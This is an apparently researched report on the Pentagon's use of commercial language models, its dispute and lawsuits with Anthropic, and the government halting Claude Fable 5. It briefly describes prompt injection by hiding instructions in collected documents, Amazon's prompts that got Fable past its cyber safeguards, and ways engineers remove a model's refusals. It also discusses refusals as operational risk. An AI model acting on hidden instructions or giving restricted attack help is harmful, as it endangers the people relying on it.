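The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a neutral party. But OpenAI's own explanation supports the more important half of the story, that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, and leaves only OpenAI's response to that request in doubt.

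### How a consumer model becomes a military one

The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level" and requires Level 5 for its sensitive unclassified data. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the versions of all three models on GenAI.mil have reached that level. Secret and top secret data require separate networks with no ordinary connection to the internet, so a copy of the model has to run on computers inside them, and technicians have to bring in each update. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said this was why he couldn't simply switch on other models when the dispute with Anthropic began.

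Hosting also affects who can supervise the model. A developer can look for signs of misuse and suspend an account when the model runs on its own servers, but it may not know what users are asking when the model runs inside a classified network. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a particular airstrike on Iran, and he said he did not know.

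The usage policy is separate from the model's refusals. The developer and the military can change the policy by rewriting their contract, but refusals come from training or filters the developer added, and they remain until an engineer changes them. The military could have a contract for "all lawful uses" and still find that the model won't discuss where to aim a missile. To stop such refusals, engineers can remove filters, rewrite the model's standing instructions or train it further on examples in which it answers military requests.

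Most people would want a consumer chatbot to keep refusing such requests. The table lists this and other cases where the two kinds of customer are likely to want different behavior.

| Situation | Consumers and businesses | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants help planning an attack | The model should refuse | The model should help an authorized user |
| A user asks where a named person lives and whom they meet | The model should protect the person's privacy | An intelligence analyst may need the answer |
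| The evidence is incomplete | A quick best guess is often good enough | The model should point out gaps and give its sources |
| The developer releases a new version | Most customers want it immediately | Commanders may want the tested version until an operation ends |
| The developer wants to check for misuse | Customers usually accept some monitoring | Secrecy may rule it out |

A count of refusals is a poor guide to whether a military model behaves well. In an invented example, soldiers make 1,000 lawful requests and 10 unlawful ones. The original model refuses 50 of the lawful requests and 9 of the unlawful ones. After engineers adjust it, it refuses 5 lawful requests and 4 unlawful ones. By total refusals, which fall from 59 to 9, the model has improved, but it now carries out six unlawful requests instead of one. A contract that set separate targets for lawful and unlawful requests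 would avoid the problem, but the two sides would first have to agree on which requests were unlawful.

The developer can then tune the model, meaning train it further for military tasks. For example, the developer might take thousands of intelligence reports, each summarized by an experienced analyst, and adjust the weights until the model's summaries resemble the analysts'. A model tuned on classified reports might reproduce parts of them, so the tuned copy would have to stay on a classified network. Engineers can instead leave the weights unchanged and give the model the relevant documents each time someone asks a question. This keeps the secrets out of the weights and is easier to update. According to Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, Anthropic said in 2025 that it would develop prototypes "built on DoD data", which could mean either method.

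For targeting, the model also has to work with other software. In the Maven Smart System, computer vision draws a yellow box around a possible target on live video, and an analyst checks the label. The software then compares nearby aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer picks one, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI office, said people had previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

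Language models have other uses in Maven. Palantir's software lets an analyst query a language model about uploaded documents, or build an assistant that draws on a particular unit's data. A former Maven official said the models could also search thousands of computer vision detections for patterns and suggest what to do next. Another feature helps staff decide what intelligence they may give to allies, and includes a searchable library of disclosure rules. An anonymous intelligence official quoted by CSIS credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Together, these increases would make targeting fifty times as fast, but the official gave no method for the estimate.

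Testing should follow each of these changes, since any of them can alter how the model behaves. OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for the Pentagon on February 9, 2026, and staff got it on August 31. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the release. Security tests can show whether data might leak, but not whether the answers are right. To check accuracy, the Pentagon would need to test a specific claim, such as that the system finds 95 of every 100 missile launchers in desert images with no more than two false alarms. It would also have to repeat the test with decoys, bad weather and each new version of the model.

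Careful testing takes time, and the Pentagon wants to move quickly. Its January 2026 strategy calls for rapid experiments with leading commercial models and the removal of "bureaucratic barriers", according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. Seven "pace-setting" projects have aggressive deadlines, and their leaders report to the deputy secretary every month.

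### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. A pop-up on Pentagon computers displayed the words "I want YOU to use AI". Fortune reported that a senior Army official and colleagues wondered whether hackers had sent it. The Pentagon had planned to include Claude, but its dispute with Anthropic prevented that. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months after Gemini.

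GenAI.mil gained users quickly, though officials have given figures that are hard to reconcile. In September 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported a total of 1.7 million users. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than that total.

| Date | Reported users | What officials counted | Source |
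|---|---|---|---|
| Early February 2026 | 1.1 million | Unique users since launch | DefenseScoop |
| April 23 | More than 1.2 million | Unique users since launch | DefenseScoop |
| June 12 | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" | DefenseScoop |
| Late June | More than 1.6 million | People who had ever used the site | CDAO |
| September 22 | 1.7 million | People who had ever used the site | Harper |
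| September 24 | More than 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

Two million people can't have used the site in one week if only 1.7 million had ever used it. The larger figure might count accounts instead of people, or include other groups of staff. Michael's June claim of 1.5 million daily users is almost certainly wrong. The Pentagon's AI office said that month that users had written "tens of millions" of prompts in six months, but 1.5 million people writing one prompt a day would have passed 100 million in 67 days. Even with 100 million prompts over the six months, 1.6 million users would have averaged only two or three each per week.

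James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave a better estimate of regular use. He said about half a million people, or roughly one in six of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel, seemed to use the site nearly every day. Even at that level of use, the Pentagon is a very large customer. Before the site existed, officials put the number of generative AI users in the department at 80,000.

One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to an email inbox or use it to build agents, programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps. Yet Pentagon leaders say that staff have made hundreds of thousands of agents on the site, so permissions may differ between users, or the official and the leaders may mean different things by "agent". Another official was so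 keen on AI that staff could not bring in a product unless they had run it through AI at least once.

The Pentagon plans to offer frontier models on its secret and top secret networks too. Its main worry is a shortage of compute. Stanley said that the shortage affected the whole industry and that the Pentagon needed to match the size of each model to the task. Consumer companies do something similar when they send easy questions to cheaper models. But in a crisis, half a million daily users writing memos could compete with intelligence staff for the same chips, and the Pentagon would have to decide who came first.

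### Venezuela and Iran

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's leader, in January 2026. Journalists reported the following month that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir software, but they did not establish what Claude did. It could have summarized documents, translated messages or helped plan the raid, and each role would carry a very different degree of responsibility for the result.

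More is publicly known about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran. CSIS found that the Maven Smart System helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had used Claude for work that included "target identification", even though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had banned it.

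In a court filing that became public in June, the government confirmed that a version of Grok had also run in Maven during operations against Iran. Stanley said the system had supported attacks with more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The government was then fighting a lawsuit over a data center, which gave it a reason to emphasize Grok's usefulness. The filing also seems to conflict with Michael's statement that the Pentagon had relied on a single model, unless Grok was added to Maven after the fighting began.

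These accounts establish that commercial language models were part of the system the military used to choose targets, but not how much the models contributed to any one decision. Computer vision could have found a target, and an officer could have approved it, without anyone using Claude or Grok. The strike totals are for Maven as a whole, so they may include strikes in which language models played no part.

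The worst known case is an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, according to Biddle. Bloomberg News questioned Amodei about this strike. Public evidence neither shows nor rules out that a language model selected the school. To find out, an investigator would need records of the users' prompts, the models' outputs and the analysts' changes.

Congress has had trouble getting even basic information. In her July 2026 *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had expanded its use of AI, including in Iran, while releasing "no meaningful information" about the contractual limits on it.

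### Are commercial models fit for targeting?

Critics argued against using commercial models in targeting well before the war. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argued that public debate had focused on whether AI could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and had neglected the surveillance and targeting systems that armies were already using. It proposed keeping military AI separate from commercial models.

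Their argument is partly about accuracy. Models can be unreliable on tasks that differ from their training, and a battlefield may differ from it in unexpected ways. The paper cites Israeli systems in Gaza, including Lavender, as a precedent for error-prone predictions that led to many civilian deaths. It acknowledges that those systems were not general-purpose models, so they are better evidence of how armies use flawed predictions than of how Claude or ChatGPT would perform. Models have also improved enormously since 2024, which weakens the general claim that they cannot handle unfamiliar tasks.

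Their security argument has held up better. The Pentagon saves money by using a model that is also sold commercially, but a rival army can buy access to the same model. It can try thousands of inputs until it finds some that mislead the model, then use them against the military version, which may have kept the same weaknesses. For example, it might hide instructions in a document that it expects American analysts to collect. Tuning and classified hosting make such attacks harder because the attacker can't test the final system, but attacks remain possible because the original model is still on public sale.

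Khlaaf and colleagues were also concerned about personal data. Developers train models on text from the internet, some of which describes real people. Information that someone published for friends or customers could help an army, American or foreign, to identify that person as a target.

The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, objects that many claims about military AI remain untested. It warns that errors can spread through a system, causing it to mark civilians as targets and miss real threats. CSIS is more favorable, concluding that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It cites Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a large gain in efficiency, but exercises put no civilians at risk, so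 the result doesn't measure the harm that targeting errors could cause in war.

The Pentagon's defense rests partly on human control. Maven recommends targets, but people check the labels its software produces and an officer orders the strike, so it differs from a weapon that picks its own targets. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the administration was missing a chance to explain this to Americans, who were making "a lot of assumptions" about autonomous weapons.

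But how well people can check targets depends on how much time they have. If 2,000 people shared the work on 1,000 targets over 24 hours, each target would get 48 hours of human attention. With 20 people, it would get 29 minutes. These figures are only illustrative, since Central Command surely had more than 20 people working on Iran and had probably studied many of the targets long before the war. But they show why faster targeting and careful review can conflict. A commander could use the time that Maven saves to examine each target more closely or to strike more targets.

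Officials also argue that holding back would be dangerous. Graham reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer, asked about calls for slower AI development, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That is a reason to have military AI, but it would apply equally to models that the Pentagon built or tested separately. The case for commercial models is mainly that they already exist and keep improving. Michael said users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. A software company would measure speed and user satisfaction for any business customer, but for targeting it matters more how often the system's output is still wrong after a person has checked it. Neither the exercise results nor the strike totals from Iran include that error rate.

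## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over who sets the limits of use

From the time US defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would choose and attack targets without a person's approval. The Pentagon accepted both limits for about two years. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing the company to support top secret projects, and it recorded no concern about Anthropic as a supplier until March 2026.

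The disagreement began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked for an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

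### From contract talks to a ban

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was already exchanging draft terms by email with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The emails stayed polite, but both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay on how democracies could abuse AI, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

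Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that bars a supplier's products from certain government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

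Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

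The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page risk assessment that Michael produced on March 2. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael sent Amodei comments on the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

That week the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products. They finished slightly late, and by early October the Pentagon had stopped using the products altogether.

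### Veto or safeguard?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In his view, the law and elected leaders determine what the armed forces may do, and a supplier should not add its own prohibitions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Anthropic's second lawsuit, made a more practical version of this argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) said that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential technology.

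As an example, Michael recalled that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer responding to an attack might not have time to call. Even without a call, an officer might have to work out whether a planned use counted as "mass" surveillance or "autonomous" warfare, and a mistake could put the Pentagon in breach of contract.

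Anthropic had separate reasons for its two limits. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough. Amodei told Michael that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Human approval matters to this argument because people can catch a model's errors. If a model chose 1,000 targets and got 1% of them wrong, a weapon that acted on its choices without review would strike 10 wrong targets. If people checked every choice and caught nine of the 10 errors, it would strike one.

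The reliability argument should weaken as models improve, and the Pentagon has its own reasons to avoid weapons that hit the wrong target. The Pentagon could test a system itself and compare its errors with those of human crews. Anthropic's best reply is that developers know about weaknesses that a customer's tests may miss, but this supports sharing evidence as much as it supports a ban.

On surveillance, the company argued that existing laws had not kept up with what AI makes possible. Suppose an agency lawfully holds location records, travel bookings and social media posts for ten million people. It would have enough analysts to study only a few of them closely, but a model could combine the records and write a profile of everyone. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), also argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United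 States from this kind of surveillance.

Better models would make this problem worse, so Anthropic's surveillance limit has a more lasting justification than its weapons limit. But the surveillance limit is harder to defend as a matter of authority, because the company was asking the government to give up something Congress had not forbidden. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI instead of leaving them to either side. If Congress had already legislated on these two uses, he argues, Anthropic would probably have been much more comfortable selling to the military.

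"Veto" also exaggerates Anthropic's power. Lin found that the company's usage policy for the Pentagon was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude, so it might never find out if the Pentagon broke the terms. Nor could it alter or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's classified systems. It could refuse to supply the next model, which would matter more the faster the technology improved.

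### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, which reached its own agreement within hours of Trump's order, said that it had added a third limit to Anthropic's two, against using its models for high-stakes automated decisions. However, the part of the contract that OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", the wording that Anthropic had refused. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

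This limit depends on Pentagon policy, which does not ban autonomous weapons. The policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and requires senior officials to review certain weapons before the military develops or fields them. OpenAI said its contract fixed the standards in place at signing, so the Pentagon could not escape them by rewriting its policy. But the Pentagon could still use the models in an autonomous weapon that the existing policy allowed, which Anthropic's terms would have prevented.

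The terms on surveillance ended up closer together. OpenAI's first version relied mainly on existing law, which Anthropic considered inadequate. After public criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment in early March that barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data the government had bought from companies. The word "intentional" leaves room for dispute over systems aimed at foreigners that also collect information about Americans.

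OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It said it would keep its own safety filters, involve security-cleared engineers, and provide its models only through the cloud, which makes them hard to build into a drone. Amodei dismissed the reported "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. But a filter that works could restrict the Pentagon more than a clause that the supplier cannot enforce. The contract's section on system oversight is blacked out, so outsiders cannot judge how much control OpenAI kept.

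### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Congress wrote the law during the Korean War with steel mills and tank factories in mind. President Biden had already applied it to AI, but only to make developers report on their training and safety tests. According to Rozenshtein, Hegseth was probably threatening to use the law's much stronger powers over production.

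The simplest of these powers lets the government put defense orders first. Suppose Anthropic's servers could handle 1,000 requests at once and 1,500 arrived, 300 of them from the Pentagon. Under a priority order, the company would have to process all 300, and its other customers would compete for the remaining 700 places. The Pentagon would get faster access to the same Claude that everyone else uses. The government often uses this power, including for software.

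The president can also require companies to accept contracts, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Courts have rarely ruled on how far these powers extend.

| What the government might demand | Would the product change? | Strength of the government's case |
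|---|---|---|
| Serve the Pentagon before other customers | No | Well established |
| Supply the existing Claude without the two contractual limits | Disputed | Uncertain, but the law's broad wording helps the government |
| Retrain Claude so that it no longer refuses certain tasks | Probably | Weaker, with unsettled free speech questions |

The second demand was the most likely one in February. The government could argue that the weights would stay the same, so it was only changing the terms of sale. Anthropic could reply that its limits were part of the service and that it did not sell Claude without them. The regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale, but they also let the Commerce Department override these exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors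 the government.

An order to retrain Claude would look much more like a demand for a new product. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one such request because the government was asking for power that Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI relied on a vaguer law, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position. But Anthropic could also argue that training a model involves editorial choices, and that forcing it to remove Claude's safeguards would violate its freedom of speech.

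Changing the contract would not remove the refusals that come from Claude's training. To be sure that Claude would answer, the Pentagon would need the order to retrain it, and its legal case for that order is weaker.

The threat could have worked without an order. Refusing to obey one is a crime, so Anthropic would probably have had to comply under protest and ask a court to intervene quickly. Rozenshtein suggests that Hegseth may have wanted the legal uncertainty, since he only needed the threat to be credible enough to change the company's behavior.

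### Why the courts disagreed

The government took four separate actions against Anthropic, and the courts left one of them standing.

| Action | What it did | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of February 27 | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Judge Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's announcement of February 27 | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Lin found it unlawful, after the government conceded that no statute authorized it |
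| Designation under Section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin found it unlawful on August 27 |
| Designation under Section 4713 | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' work for the Pentagon | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on September 25, by 2 votes to 1 |

Hegseth based the designation on two rarely used laws. Lawfare, a legal publication, counted only one earlier publicly reported use of either. Anthropic had to bring separate lawsuits because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws, Section 4713, to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and neither lawsuit was about whether it had to keep buying Claude.

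Congress passed what became Section 3252 because it feared that foreign suppliers could hide malicious code in military systems. Under this law, the danger must come from an "adversary" who might sabotage such a system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise undermine it. Lin concluded that this language covers secret attacks. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and she did not think stubborn bargaining made an American company an adversary.

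She also found that the Pentagon had ignored its own procedures. The law requires the secretary to decide that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth stated the conclusion but discussed no alternatives. The regulations require a risk assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence chief, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

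The Pentagon's explanation of the danger changed during the case. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude before or during a military operation. Anthropic then submitted evidence that it had no access to deployed models, and a week later Michael mentioned only the risk that a future version might contain sabotage. The Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the main difference left was that the government did not trust Anthropic.

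Section 4713, from 2018, is broader because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or manipulate how it works. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found "ample support" for the exclusion. Anthropic admitted that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these refusals had stopped government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

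The difference in wording explains only part of the split, because the judges also interpreted the same events differently. One set of refusals affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem and that nobody had suggested malice. The dispute over the operation abroad began when an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, questioned Claude's use. Anthropic took no action, and before the ban Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection. Lin saw no sign of sabotage in this, while the majority in Washington asked whether the Pentagon could count on Claude.

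The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Michael had written that the risk rose partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded from this and from Hegseth's public complaints about the company's "arrogance" that the government was punishing speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Lin was also ruling on the much wider bans of February 27, which are harder to explain as a choice of supplier.

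Their rulings on fair procedure conflict too. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, since the government had shown no emergency. The D.C. Circuit accepted prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards. Section 4713 lets the government delay notice in urgent national security cases, but Michael's email about being "very close" to a deal makes the urgency hard to believe.

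The majority's best point is that a military shouldn't have to depend on a product that may refuse to work, even if the supplier means no harm. But other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI said it would keep its own safety filters. If refusals alone were enough, the Pentagon could exclude almost any frontier model under Section 4713. The ruling therefore gives the government wide discretion over which developers to exclude.

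Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, but this is almost certainly a slip, since that was the majority's view. At the hearing in May, Henderson had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its interpretation, although what Congress said about the law points to a different kind of threat.

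On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to accept because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and appeals courts seldom grant such requests.

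### What the break cost

Anthropic could easily afford to lose its two-year Pentagon contract, worth at most $200 million, but the wider bans were a much greater danger. The company told Lin that the bans would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned a planned investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

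These losses are hard to see in Anthropic's accounts because its revenue was growing so fast. A $3 billion loss over the year from the dispute would have equaled about 16 days of sales at the third-quarter 2026 rate. Reuters reported in September that the company still maintains the designation has cost it billions.

The government argued in court that Anthropic's rising valuation showed the company did not need protection. Lin replied that Anthropic had been doing business under an injunction since March 26, when she suspended the widest bans. Its growth since then is therefore weak evidence of what those bans would have done. The surviving designation may also affect more business than the law requires. It covers work for the Pentagon, but after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's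 *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor might find that simpler than proving that Claude was not used in a military project.

The Pentagon has not published what it spent on replacing Claude. Its staff had to install and test other models on classified networks and connect them to software such as the Maven Smart System. Contractors had similar work. Trade associations told Lin that their members were reengineering products for the government, without clear guidance on what to do about work Claude had already helped produce.

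The switch took about seven months, and for part of that time the United States was at war with Iran and still using Claude. The lasting damage to Maven seems small, since Michael said its users preferred the replacements. But the Pentagon made it harder for itself to use Anthropic's later models. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was already deploying the company's new Mythos model.

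### How much leverage each side had

Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year. The company estimated that the wider bans could cost it at least $2 billion in 2026. By threatening Anthropic's other business, the government raised the potential cost of refusing about twentyfold or more. Lin's injunction removed most of that added cost within a month. Without it, Anthropic might have found it much harder to keep refusing, especially as it was preparing to sell shares.

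Anthropic had leverage because the Pentagon needed time to replace Claude, but the company chose to use little of it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Withdrawing support during a war might have forced Hegseth to resume negotiations, but it would also have confirmed his claim that the military could not rely on the company. Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition.

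Neither side got the other to accept its terms. The Pentagon obtained the models it needed elsewhere, mainly because Anthropic's competitors were willing to sign. Anthropic kept its two limits but lost any influence over how the Pentagon used AI. Its refusal may have helped strengthen OpenAI's terms on surveillance, since the publicity meant that appearing less careful would have hurt OpenAI.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling may further weaken the position of the next developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. A smaller company that earned half its revenue from defense contractors could not withstand being designated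 a supply chain risk as Anthropic did, and might accept an "all lawful uses" clause before anyone threatened it.

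## Claude Mythos and Fable: the state's say over who may use a commercial model

While Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over how the armed forces could use Claude, other parts of the US government considered who else should have it. In April 2026 Anthropic judged a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general sale and offered it only to selected organizations. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone.

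### A product, a defense and a weapon

Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider steal data or take over a computer. A company that finds a vulnerability in its own software can fix it, but a criminal who finds it first can write an exploit, which is code that uses the vulnerability to break in. Intelligence agencies protect their own government's networks and also break into those of other countries.

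People who look for software flaws, whether to fix or exploit them, all begin by reading code for errors. They can therefore use the same model, and its developer often cannot tell them apart. A request to check a hospital's billing software for flaws looks much the same whether it comes from the hospital or from a thief who has copied the code.

Mythos Preview could also carry out attacks. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the model completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack would take people about 20 hours. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If so, the advance was worth more to attackers than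 to defenders, who mainly need to find and fix flaws.

Anthropic gave the model to technology companies and other organizations responsible for important software through a program called Project Glasswing. The federal government got access after the company negotiated with the White House. No law required Anthropic to hold the model back. Its lead was brief, since OpenAI had a model with similar abilities by early May.

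The government wanted Mythos for more than defense. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model to help find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, presumably for future cyber operations. The reports do not establish what the agency found or whether it used the results in an attack.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that appear to involve help with an attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well.

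This caution has a commercial cost. Suppose Fable receives a million security-related requests a day, 10,000 of them harmful. If Anthropic tightens a classifier so that it catches 99% of the harmful requests instead of 95%, it stops another 400 a day. If the tighter classifier also blocks 15% of legitimate requests instead of 5%, another 99,000 of those fail each day. These figures are invented, but they show why a company selling to programmers can't block everything that looks suspicious.

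### How the government stopped Fable 5

The complaint against Fable came from Amazon, which hosts Claude on its cloud, has invested in Anthropic and develops its own AI models. Amazon's researchers had found a series of prompts that got Fable to give information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials on June 11. It is unclear who initiated the tests. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, while Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security.

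Accounts of the next day differ. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. A person familiar with the company told Fortune that it had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and had heard nothing beforehand about a threat to national security. Amodei spoke to officials several times and argued that Amazon had found a narrow gap in the safeguards, not a way around all of them.

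Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Nolan describes the order as the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

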